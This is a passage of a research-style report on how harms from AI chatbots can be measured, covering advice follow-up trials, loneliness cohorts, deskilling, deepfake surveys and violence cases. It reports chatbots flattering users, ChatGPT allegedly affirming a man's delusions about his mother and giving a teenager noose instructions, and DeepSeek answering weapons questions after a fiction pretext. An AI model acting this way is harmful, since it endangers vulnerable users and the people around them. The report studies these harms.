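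These ratings measure intentions. The experiments' closest measure of behaviour was a letter to the other person in the conflict, in which 50% of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Writing a letter for a study is much easier than facing an angry friend, and the researchers did not observe what participants did afterwards in their own lives. The experiments also had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The difference may therefore have arisen because the flattering replies discouraged apologies, the critical ones encouraged them, or both.

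Longer studies have examined what happens to relationships after the chat. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran five studies with 3,075 participants, one of which lasted three weeks. They measured how people experienced contact with others, which is closer to a real consequence than a planned apology, but friends and partners might describe the same contact differently. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They found that seeking advice from AI could change how willing people said they were to ask other people for advice. The study ended with a survey after the fifth conversation, so it could not show whom participants asked the next time they had a problem.

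### Asking again two to three weeks later

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked people what they had done with a chatbot's advice. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recruited a sample of 2,302 British adults that broadly matched the census. In July 2025 each participant talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

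The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Across these groups, the instructions to GPT-4o varied in how much they stressed safety, how concrete they asked the advice to be, and whether they included personal details about the participant. The ninth group talked about hobbies or interests. About 95% of participants returned for a second session two to three weeks later.

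Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Personal details raised the share slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. Even among those who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice, so people did not become much more cautious when more was at stake.

GPT-4o may have changed the behaviour of fewer than the three-quarters of people who said they had followed its advice. In the hobby group, 59.5% also said they had followed advice from the chat. Some participants may have said yes because they thought the researchers expected it, and others may already have been planning to do what GPT-4o suggested, such as taking more exercise.

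Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and other matters into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the hobby group, but the difference was no longer detectable by the second session. In both groups, people who followed the advice improved more than those who did not, probably because motivated people both follow suggestions and feel better.

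About 6% to 8% of participants in each group had clearly worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at follow-up, which was more than 100 people across the eight advice groups. Symptoms worsened about as often among people who had talked about hobbies, but a survey that reached only the people whose symptoms worsened after getting advice could have made GPT-4o's advice look dangerous.

The hobby group also used GPT-4o, so the trial compares two kinds of chatbot conversation and cannot show whether people would have done better without a chatbot or with advice from a friend. The researchers also filtered out potentially harmful replies. Without the filter, 22 participants would have received at least one. The trial was also too small to detect rare harms. If the advice seriously hurt one person in 1,000, only about two of the roughly 2,000 people who received it would be affected.

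A trial of career advice by Soh and colleagues included a group without AI. According to *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), which analyses the trial's data, participants reflected on their careers over ten days, either with a GPT-4o agent or in a journal. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. This could harm a student who gives up on medicine after one discouraging chat, but help one who never wanted to be a doctor. To find out whether the change was good for the students, researchers would have to ask them again after they had chosen a course or a job.

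### Checking what people did against records

In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people who said after the chat that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report later that they had done so. Intentions are therefore useful evidence, but because the same person supplied both answers, an independent record is a better check on whether they followed the advice.

Some medical chatbots ask users what they plan to do, so their logs record users' intentions. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* analyses 116,890 sessions with Symptomate, a public symptom checker, including users' statements about what care they would seek next. Symptomate is not connected to any health system, so its logs cannot show whether users sought that care.

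Even a hospital's own chatbot may not be connected to its patient records. In 2019 Sutter Health, a California health system with 24 hospitals, put a symptom checker on its website and patient portal. The sessions were anonymous, and researchers could not link them to patients' files, according to *Use Characteristics and Triage Acuity of a Digital Symptom Checker*.

In a later study of a symptom checker from the same company, Ada Health, researchers asked patients of a large private hospital network in Portugal about their plans before and after an assessment, then used health records and surveys to find out what they did. The company's paper, *Care utilization*, reports that 38.5% of patients who had planned an emergency visit chose less urgent care. The company presents this as a success, which it would be if those patients had minor complaints, but it would be a serious harm if some of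 them were having heart attacks. Researchers could tell which happened from the patients' later diagnoses, but not from the percentage alone.

### Money, law and tax

No trial appears to have followed people after a chatbot gave them financial or legal advice. The nearest evidence is a study by Luettgau and colleagues, in which more than 60% of people said they had followed high-stakes advice. The study's automated grader counted large investments and legal commitments as high-stakes, but also marriages and career changes.

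The result of financial advice is a poor guide to its quality, because someone who puts all their savings into one company's shares may still make money. Users can also easily overlook a loss. Suppose a chatbot recommends a fund to a woman that charges one percentage point more a year than a similar one. If she invests £10,000 and earns 4% a year after fees instead of 5%, she will have about £21,900 after 20 years instead of £26,500. If surveyed, she would probably say the advice had worked, because her money had more than doubled.

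Legal advice can do harm by keeping a case out of court. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that it is too late to reclaim a deposit, the tenant may never file a claim, and the court will have no record of the dispute. A survey could find the tenant, but a lawyer would have to read the chat and the lease to recognise the loss. Tax offices are more likely to discover a deduction someone wrongly claimed than one someone failed to claim, and they may take years to check either.

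| Field | Who holds a record of the result | Would a follow-up survey be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Clinics, hospitals and pharmacies | For visits and missed doses, often; for diagnoses, no |
| Relationships | Usually nobody, though courts record divorces | Often, especially if both people answer |
| Careers | Employers, colleges and tax offices | Usually, if researchers wait long enough |
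| Money | Banks, pension funds and brokers | For large losses, yes; for high fees or missed gains, no |
| Law | Courts, but only if someone files a case | Only if a lawyer also reviews the case |
| Tax | The tax office | Only for errors that someone has already found |

### Benefits that nobody records

The result of good advice that people act on later is as hard to see in a log as the result of bad advice, and it may not appear in any other record either. If the chatbot had firmly told the man with the bruises to keep taking his tablets, and he had done so, he might never have had the stroke, and the hospital would have had no stroke to record. Suppose 10,000 patients are thinking of stopping their blood thinner, and a firm answer reduces strokes among them from 90 to 70. Twenty people have avoided a stroke, but neither they nor their doctors can know who they are. Researchers could detect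 the benefit only by comparing groups, for example by randomly assigning patients to different versions of the answer and counting strokes in hospital records.

A provider that learns only about harms may make its chatbot too cautious. Sending everyone with a headache to hospital would catch more brain bleeds but also fill emergency departments with people who needed only a painkiller. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* treats overly relaxed advice as the more serious error because it can delay life-saving treatment, while overly urgent advice mainly leads to extra medical visits. A provider would need to know how often each error occurs to set the right level of caution.

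It is easier to collect experts' opinions of advice than to find out what happens when people follow it. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. Without knowing the source of each reply, these raters ranked answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human replies, and the gap was wider when they judged likely long-term benefit. The rankings are good evidence that the advice looked sensible to informed readers, but the people who wrote the posts never received the AI's answers, so the study could not show whether the advice would have helped them.

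Follow-up studies also have to measure the right benefit at the right time. A general well-being score can miss benefits that have little to do with mood. For example, if a chatbot persuades a man to have a mole checked and a doctor removes an early skin cancer, he may feel no happier three weeks later, and perhaps more anxious, even though the advice helped him.

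## How can slow changes in mental health, dependence and skill be detected?

Someone who gradually grows lonelier or loses a skill can seldom say when the change began. Imagine a woman who starts chatting with a companion bot for 20 minutes an evening in January. By June she chats for two hours, sleeps an hour less and has stopped going to choir practice. Every message on both sides is friendly, so a provider that checked each one would find nothing wrong. She might not notice the change either, because each week is much like the one before.

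### Harm without a harmful message

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that mental health risk often builds up over a long exchange. They say compulsive use, disrupted sleep, withdrawal from other people and a narrowing of attention around the chatbot can develop even when no message is overtly unsafe. Most safety tests grade only a chatbot's final reply in a short scripted exchange, an approach Morrin and colleagues compare to an alcohol programme that treats only people who are already visibly jaundiced. Newer tests tend to run for five turns, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks.

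Short tests also miss failures that appear late in a conversation. In October 2025, OpenAI published a test of 40-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm. An August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as the conversations went on, while the October version was steadier.

Morrin and colleagues want testers to grade the whole dialogue, turn by turn. Suppose two chatbots both end a 40-turn dialogue by confirming a user's delusion, but one resisted until turn 38 and the other gave in at turn 4. Testers who graded only the last reply would give both the same grade, but counting the turns before the first failure would show the difference.

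These examples support only part of the argument. The deaths followed months of conversation, which fits a gradual build-up. But in the best-known case, the chatbot also allegedly gave a 16-year-old instructions for tying a noose, which a check of individual messages could have caught. The evidence of harm from conversations with no harmful message comes mostly from surveys and clinicians' impressions.

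Grading whole dialogues would not be enough, because two people can write the same words in very different states of mind, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Morrin and colleagues therefore propose asking people after a chat how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their belief and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would then find out how those people slept that night and what they did afterwards.

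### Lonely before the first chat

Researchers can use four main designs to test whether chatbots cause such changes. Ordered from the weakest evidence of cause to the strongest, they are a one-off survey, a cohort study, a natural experiment (in which an outside event changes some people's exposure but not others') and a randomized trial.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,847 people. About 10% used generative AI every day, and their odds of at least moderate depression were 30% higher than other people's. If 20% of the others had depression that severe, about 25% of daily users would. The survey measured use and mood at the same time, so it cannot rule out that depression leads people to use AI more.

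Reverse causation can produce a large false effect. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are lonely and that chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Lonely people are keener on chatbots, so 40% of them become heavy users, compared with 10% of the rest. Over the next year, a quarter of the lonely people recover and 5% of the others become lonely, whether or not they use a chatbot.

| | Heavy users | Everyone else |
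|---|---|---|
| Lonely at the start | 80 of 160 (50%) | 120 of 840 (14%) |
| Lonely a year later | 64 of 160 (40%) | 126 of 840 (15%) |
| Of those lonely at the start, still lonely | 60 of 80 (75%) | 90 of 120 (75%) |
| Of those not lonely at the start, now lonely | 4 of 80 (5%) | 36 of 720 (5%) |

A survey on either date would find far more loneliness among heavy users. Researchers who surveyed the same people on both dates could compare those who started out alike, as in the last two rows, and would correctly find no effect.

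However, repeated surveys would need a good measure of loneliness. If the first survey missed a quarter of the lonely people, it would count 50 of them as not lonely, including 20 heavy users. Among the people recorded as not lonely, 19% of the heavy users and 8% of the others would be lonely a year later, so chatbots would again look harmful. Repeated surveys also cannot rule out confounders that arise between them, such as a divorce.

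### Following the same people for a year

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tested whether social chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts social chatbot use among adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that they surveyed 2,149 adults up to four times over 12 months, and that at any one time 26% to 30% had recently used chatbots socially.

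Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. They found the link from chatbot use to later isolation only when they measured isolation with a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection.

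In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the difference by saying that a few months of chatbot use could affect how isolated people feel without changing their more settled view of their social lives. That is plausible, but a single question is also a rougher measure, and the example above shows how rough measurement can create a false effect. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory. They also asked about breakups and other major life events and found that these did not lead to more chatbot use, which makes one alternative explanation less likely. Fewer than half of the participants (979) answered all four surveys.

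*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed people who already used Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Of the 1,182 people who took the first survey, 439 (37%) answered again about 12 months later. Those who used chatbots more intensively at the start did not have significantly lower well-being at the end, once the researchers accounted for their earlier well-being and their current use.

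Zhang and colleagues did find small indirect links between heavy use and lower well-being. Heavy users at the start tended to still be heavy users a year later, when heavy users had lower well-being and spent less time with other people in person. A rise of one standard deviation (a common unit for the spread of scores) in intensity of use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and a rise of one standard deviation in time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying the two gives the size of the indirect link through time with people, a fall in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations, which is far too small for any one person to notice.

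This small link does not establish that chatbots displaced friends. The second survey measured current chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so we can't tell which changed first, just as with a one-off survey. Someone whose friends moved away during the year could report less company, lower well-being and more chatbot use, even if the chatbot use caused neither of the other changes. The study also had no group of non-users, and the 63% of participants who did not return for the second survey may have fared better or worse than those who did.

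Results from other cohorts differ. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, students who felt supported by chatbots were later less lonely, but also more anxious around other people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. These studies more consistently find that distress leads to chatbot use than the reverse.

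### Changes that users did not choose

A natural experiment can help when people's exposure to an AI changes for reasons unrelated to their mood. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes an attempt at this using public Reddit posts by nearly 2,000 users of the companion app Replika. Researchers compared each user's language in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app, with similar people as a control group. After the first mention, users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

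The comparison is stronger than a one-off survey because it covers two years and doesn't rely on memory. But these people chose whether and when to start using Replika. Someone may download it in the week their marriage ends, and their later posts would be sadder with or without the app. They may also first mention Replika months after their first chat with it. An outage, or a feature that reaches one country six months before a neighbouring one, would be a cleaner test because users don't choose the date.

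Studies of these slow changes need a comparison group of people who don't use chatbots, because social life was changing before chatbots arrived. According to the Association for Psychological Science, an analysis of recordings from more than 2,000 people found that the number of words they spoke per day fell by 28% between 2005 and 2019. Researchers who followed only chatbot users could easily mistake a long decline like this for an effect of the app.

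### Trials lasting days or weeks

Random assignment puts similar numbers of lonely people in every group. Besides the trials by Ibrahim and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues, at least four other randomized trials have followed people for several weeks. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, compared text and voice versions of a chatbot, and personal and impersonal conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested five versions of the open-weight model Llama, whose tone ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for friendship. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games. *AI for Proactive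 Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested the well-being app Flourish on students.

| Trial | People | Length | Randomly assigned group without a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | None |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | None |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Yes, but surveyed only at the start and end |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | 5 days | None |
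| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Word games |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 | 6 weeks | Waiting list |

Three of the six studies only compare one kind of chatbot with another, so they cannot show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues has the same limitation.

Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of the chatbot's version or the type of conversation on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures. But the study did not randomly assign how much people used it, so this second finding is as open to reverse causation as one from a cohort study.

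Kirk and colleagues asked people to talk to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday. On average, the warm versions made no difference to emotional health compared with the cold ones (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). This estimate of the average is precise, but it could miss serious harm to a few people. If one person in 100 got worse by two standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.02, well inside the interval.

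The same trial did find signs of dependence. People rated the warm versions as 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. They also felt about 6 points sadder than the other group when conversations ended. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also seen in addiction. They classed 23% of participants as showing it, and estimated about 4 extra cases per 100 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one.

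The label sounds more clinical than the measurement behind it. The researchers sorted people by whether two ratings rose or fell over the month. If both ratings had moved at random, about a quarter of people would have landed in this group, so the difference between the warm and cold groups is better evidence than the 23%. Much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose access. To call it dependence in the everyday sense, researchers would need to find people who had tried and failed to cut down, or who had neglected work or sleep.

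Kirk and colleagues also found that people who discussed their feelings with the chatbot had slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations, than people who discussed British politics. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once, the politics group had improved and the feelings group had stayed the same. The emotional conversations may therefore have displaced something better without doing direct damage, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies.

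In the trial by Akbulut and colleagues, people in every group felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and giving it a memory of earlier chats or a profile from a questionnaire made no detectable difference to closeness. The researchers had planned for 380 people per group to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations but ended up with fewer, so they could have missed smaller effects. After five days, people who had used the version with memory or the one without personal data were less comfortable asking friends or experts for advice than before. The trial had no comparison group without AI, so it is hard to say whether the chats caused this.

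In a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who used a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social contact than people who used a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They spent as much time with others as the neutral group did. This does not contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that chatbot use is linked to less company, because both groups in the trial used a chatbot. Three weeks may also be too short for friendships to lapse; the woman who gave up choir practice did so over five months.

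Cachia and colleagues found that by the sixth week, students with the Flourish app scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on positive feelings than those on the waiting list, and their loneliness had fallen faster. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and students who know they are on a waiting list have less reason to report feeling better. The researchers suspect that part of the benefit came from the app's suggestions to do things with other people, which a general chatbot may not make.

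Researchers disagree about how chatbots compare with human company. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* reports studies in which a companion chatbot eased loneliness as much as contact with a person. In a trial that Dunn describes to the Association for Psychological Science, talking to a randomly chosen fellow student reduced students' loneliness more than talking to a supportive chatbot, which did no better than keeping a journal. A chatbot could ease loneliness straight after a chat without affecting it some weeks later. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant benefit or harm to social health, but with about 90 people per group they would probably have missed any effect smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, which is twice the size of the effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found.

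### How many people a study needs

Trials of this size are useless for rare illnesses. The number needed depends on the risk without the exposure, *p*₁, and the risk with it, *p*₂. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

people. The difference is squared, so halving it roughly quadruples the number. The next table applies the formula to the rate of first psychotic episodes used earlier, 27 per 100,000 people a year, and to a much more common outcome.

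| Outcome | Change to detect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly worse depression or anxiety | From 7% to 10% | 1,350 |
| First psychotic episode within a year | Doubling | 87,000 |
| First psychotic episode within a year | 50% rise | 291,000 |
| First psychotic episode within a year | 20% rise | 1.6 million |
| First psychotic episode within a year | 1% rise | 584 million |

With 87,000 people in each group, researchers would expect about 23 first episodes in the comparison group and 47 in the chatbot group, a total of about 70 cases from following 174,000 people for a year. These figures assume that everyone stays in the study and uses the chatbot as instructed. If half of the chatbot group never opened the chatbot, a true doubling would look like a 50% rise, and each group would need 291,000 people.

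A trial with no cases of psychosis is weak evidence of safety. If none of 1,000 people becomes psychotic, the true risk could still be as high as about 0.3%, because at that risk there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). In general, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of people in the trial. A risk of 0.3% is 300 per 100,000, which is 11 times the normal rate if the trial lasts a year. If the trial lasts four weeks, it is more than 140 times the normal rate, because only about 2 in 100,000 people would normally become psychotic in that time. Trials that exclude people with a history of serious mental illness, to protect them, provide even less evidence about those most at risk.

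Trials therefore suit outcomes that many people experience within weeks or months, such as changes in mood, loneliness, sleep, attachment to the chatbot or time spent with friends. First episodes of psychosis, psychiatric admissions and suicides require national registers, which can cover millions of people for years at little extra cost per person. Even if exactly half of the people studied used chatbots heavily, detecting a 20% rise in psychosis would take 3.2 million people, close to the number of working-age adults in Denmark.

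Registers contain the outcome but normally no information about chatbot use. To add it, Morrin and colleagues propose that clinicians report suspected cases, patients donate transcripts, and researchers link both to health records. A huge sample reduces random error but not bias. If people in the early stages of psychosis start talking to chatbots at night, chatbot use will seem to cause psychosis, and a register of five million people will give a very precise estimate of this false effect. Researchers can reduce the problem by ignoring any use that began in the year before the diagnosis, although some people have symptoms for longer than that.

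### Skills that fade while the tool works

Loss of skill is the clearest case of a harm missing from providers' logs, because it appears only when people work without the tool. Suppose a programmer solves 6 of 10 test problems unaided in January and then works with an AI assistant all year. In December she solves 9 of 10 with the assistant and 4 of 10 without it, but only the assisted result is in the provider's log. Estimating how much of the drop from 6 to 4 the assistant caused requires a comparison with colleagues who did not use it. If they fell from 6 to 5, perhaps because the December problems were harder, the assistant accounts for only half of her two-problem drop.

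The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting these growths. After that, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the system. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

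Before the system was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when working without the system, they found one in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, so inexperience cannot explain the fall. The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the system's prompts may search less attentively when it is off.

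The drop could have other explanations. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have differed, although the researchers adjusted for age and sex. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, still fewer than they had found unaided before. This suggests that something besides the doctors' skill had changed, such as the workload or the patients. The study had no group of doctors who never used the system, and with only 19 doctors, a few bad months for some of them could account for much of the drop. A trial could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months and then test all of them without it.

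Students may fail to gain a skill in the first place. Suppose a university gives an AI tutor to randomly chosen sections of a course, and final grades in those sections are 0.4 standard deviations lower than in the others. If grades follow a bell curve, the average student with the tutor would rank about 34th from the bottom among 100 students without one. The provider's log from that term might still look excellent, with students asking questions and finishing their exercises.

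Even then, final grades would be an imperfect measure of unaided skill. They usually combine examinations with coursework that students can do with any chatbot, and instructors differ in how strictly they mark. Giving everyone the same closed-book test, marked by people who did not know which students had the tutor, would solve both problems. But such a trial would measure only the effect of access, so it could not show whether the students who relied on the tutor most were the ones who fell behind.

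How long a loss of skill lasts also matters, but Budzyń and colleagues could not tell this from three months of examinations. Retesting doctors after several weeks without the tool could distinguish a habit of relying on it from a lasting loss of skill. If the Polish doctors returned to finding adenomas in 28% of patients after a month without AI, regular sessions with the system switched off might be enough to preserve their skill. If they stayed at 22%, their patients would be at greater risk whenever the system was down.

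## How are harms to people who never used the system found?

People harmed by an AI system they never used have no account with its provider and leave no ratings in its log. If doctors who rely on AI become worse at spotting growths without it, for example, their patients have no reason to suspect the software. Many third parties, including people misled by text that someone else copied from a chatbot, never learn that AI was involved. Those who do find out may not know which company to complain to.

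How much a provider can learn from its logs depends on the harm. If a user asks for a naked picture of a named classmate, the harm is clear from the request. If a man tells a chatbot every night that his mother is spying on him, there is only a hint that she is in danger. If a firm uses AI to draft the reports its trainees used to write, a graduate may miss out on a job even though every conversation is harmless.

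### Sexual deepfakes

The best recent survey of victims of sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images or videos made with AI, comes from Australia. *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help-seeking* (Cubitt, Logos and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,894 people aged 16 to 18 in March and April 2026. Of those surveyed, 6.4% said someone had used the internet or a phone to share sexual images of them without their consent. Within this group, 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 35%) said AI had been involved, which is about 1.7% of everyone surveyed, or roughly 30 people.

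The true share could be higher, because Cubitt and colleagues counted "I don't know" as no AI involvement. They also expect victims to recognise an altered image by remembering whether they had posed for it, but victims can only do this if they see the image. A girl whose picture circulates in a group chat she doesn't belong to would answer no to the first question. However, the question about AI also covered voice changing and language models, so some of the 26% may not have involved a fake image.

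Among all the young people surveyed, about 1.9% of boys and 1.5% of girls reported image sharing that involved AI. With roughly 18 boys and 13 girls affected, chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers conclude that AI-facilitated abuse disproportionately targeted boys. Among those whose images had been shared, 37.5% of boys and 19.7% of girls reported AI involvement, but girls were more likely than boys to have had their images shared (7.5% against 5.0%).

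*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) surveyed people in ten countries about deepfake pornography. *New research finds teens are making sexual deepfakes of people they know* (Fowler) reports survey findings about American teenagers. *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey of people about their own behaviour.

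Hotlines count reports or images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, gives its 2025 total in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). SWGfL's *Revenge Porn Helpline Handles Record Number of Cases in 2025* gives the figures for Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline.

| Source | What the figure counts | Result |
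|---|---|---|
| Cubitt and colleagues | Australians aged 16 to 18 whose sexual images someone shared without consent, with AI involved | About 1.7% |
| Umbach and colleagues | Victims of deepfake pornography in ten countries | 2.2% of over 16,000 people |
| Fowler | US teenagers who had made sexualised AI images or knew someone who had | Nearly 20% of 1,314 |
| Hedrih | People in three countries who had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes | 3.2% of over 7,000 |
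| IWF | Realistic AI images and videos of child sexual abuse that the IWF identified in 2025 | 8,029, up 14% in a year |
| SWGfL | Reports of intimate image abuse of any kind in 2025, including real images | Nearly 25,000, up 11% in a year |

Asking people who make deepfakes avoids one weakness of victim surveys, because a maker knows that the image is fake and whom it shows. But makers may not admit what they did, and one maker can have many victims. *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes*, from Britain's National Police Chiefs' Council, mentions a creator who had posted more than 1,800 videos. The number of images is also a poor guide to the number of victims, since one child's face may appear in hundreds of them.

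Hotline figures can rise for reasons other than more abuse. British children can report sexual images of themselves through the Report Remove service. In the first half of 2026, analysts there confirmed more AI-generated or otherwise manipulated images than in the whole of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Since 2025, children have been able to mark an image as faked, which may have made such images easier to identify. The category also includes images altered with ordinary photo editing.

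The NPCC says that only 4% of people who reported abuse to the Revenge Porn Helpline had also reported it to the police. If that share rose to 8%, police figures would double without any increase in abuse.

Some victims tell a chatbot instead. Cubitt and colleagues asked young people who had experienced either image sharing or sexual requests from adults whether they had told anyone. Of those who had, 18.7% had told an AI and 13.2% had told an authority such as a teacher, doctor, helpline or police officer. A provider's log may therefore contain a victim's account of the abuse, but that provider may have had no part in making the image.

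An image service's log can contain the original photo, the request and the result, but not where the user sent the picture or what happened to the person in it. The log entries could look the same for a girl who changes schools after a picture of her reaches her whole year and for a girl who never hears that one was made. A blocked request doesn't prove that the provider prevented harm, because the user may have made the picture with another tool.

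When someone runs an open-weight image model on a home computer, no provider logs the requests. A fall in abusive requests to commercial services could therefore mean that users have moved to such models. Victim surveys and hotlines can still detect abusive images made this way, because a victim can report an image without knowing which program produced it.

### Violence in the family

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old man in Greenwich, Connecticut, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, according to the police and the state medical examiner (Carrier Management, 2025). Soelberg had talked to ChatGPT for months about his fear that people were watching him and trying to kill him.

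The evidence about ChatGPT's role comes from public chats and a lawsuit against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), the chatbot affirmed his beliefs that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him through his car's vents. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing her or himself. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give Adams's estate the full chat history. The missing conversations might include such a discussion, or show the chatbot trying to calm him down.

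Someone who read only the public chats would have found a frightened man and the name of the woman he feared, but no plan to attack her. Many people complain to chatbots about relatives. Suppose 100,000 users a year say that a relative is plotting against them, and 10 of them later seriously injure that relative. A provider that found all 100,000 would still have to work out which 10 were dangerous.

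Wikipedia's *Deaths linked to chatbots* describes an 18-year-old in Wales who asked DeepSeek's chatbot about weapons before murdering his mother in October 2025. The chatbot refused at first, but answered after he said he was writing a book about serial killers. A real novelist could have written the same messages, so their meaning became clear only after the killing, when the victim could no longer report anything.

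Forensic psychiatrists, who assess people for the courts, can ask about chatbots after a crime. One Californian psychiatrist found chatbot-intensified delusions in two of about 30 people charged with violent felonies. Becker's Behavioral Health reports that both people's delusions had intensified before the crime and that both had developed messianic beliefs. That is about 7% of the group, but even if the 30 were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%. The figure also doesn't measure how often chatbot users become violent. Estimating that would require knowing how many people with similar delusions used chatbots in the same way and hurt nobody.

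A forensic psychiatrist can compare the person's account with chats, medical records and relatives' statements, and may be able to date the start of a delusion. But the psychiatrist cannot observe what would have happened without the chatbot, and heavy use may have been a symptom of the delusion. A criminal court decides whether the defendant committed the crime and was responsible for it, which may not require a finding about the chatbot. A civil court can decide whether a company is legally liable, but if the parties settle, it may never rule on the cause.

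A coroner's inquest into a death can reveal that the person had used a chatbot beforehand. At an inquest in Winchester in March 2026, the court heard that a 16-year-old boy had asked ChatGPT about suicide hours before he took his own life, according to The Guardian's *Teenager died after asking ChatGPT* (2026). His parents had not known he was struggling, but police found the conversation. Newsbomb's *Βρετανία* reports that the coroner, who had read the exchange, said ChatGPT had shown some concern but had not ended the conversation. He was worried about the effects of such software but felt unable to intervene because its use was so widespread.

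That boy was himself a user. No coroner appears to have published a finding in 2026 that a chatbot contributed to the death of someone who had not used it.

Coroners in England and Wales could help reveal such a pattern. When they find circumstances that create a risk of future deaths, they must report them to someone who may be able to act, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*, most of these reports appear online. But Carter (2026) warns that coroners use the reports inconsistently, and quotes researchers who found that only one in five suicides was in the correct category. Anyone looking for deaths linked to chatbots would therefore need to search the full text.

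### Jobs that firms never offered

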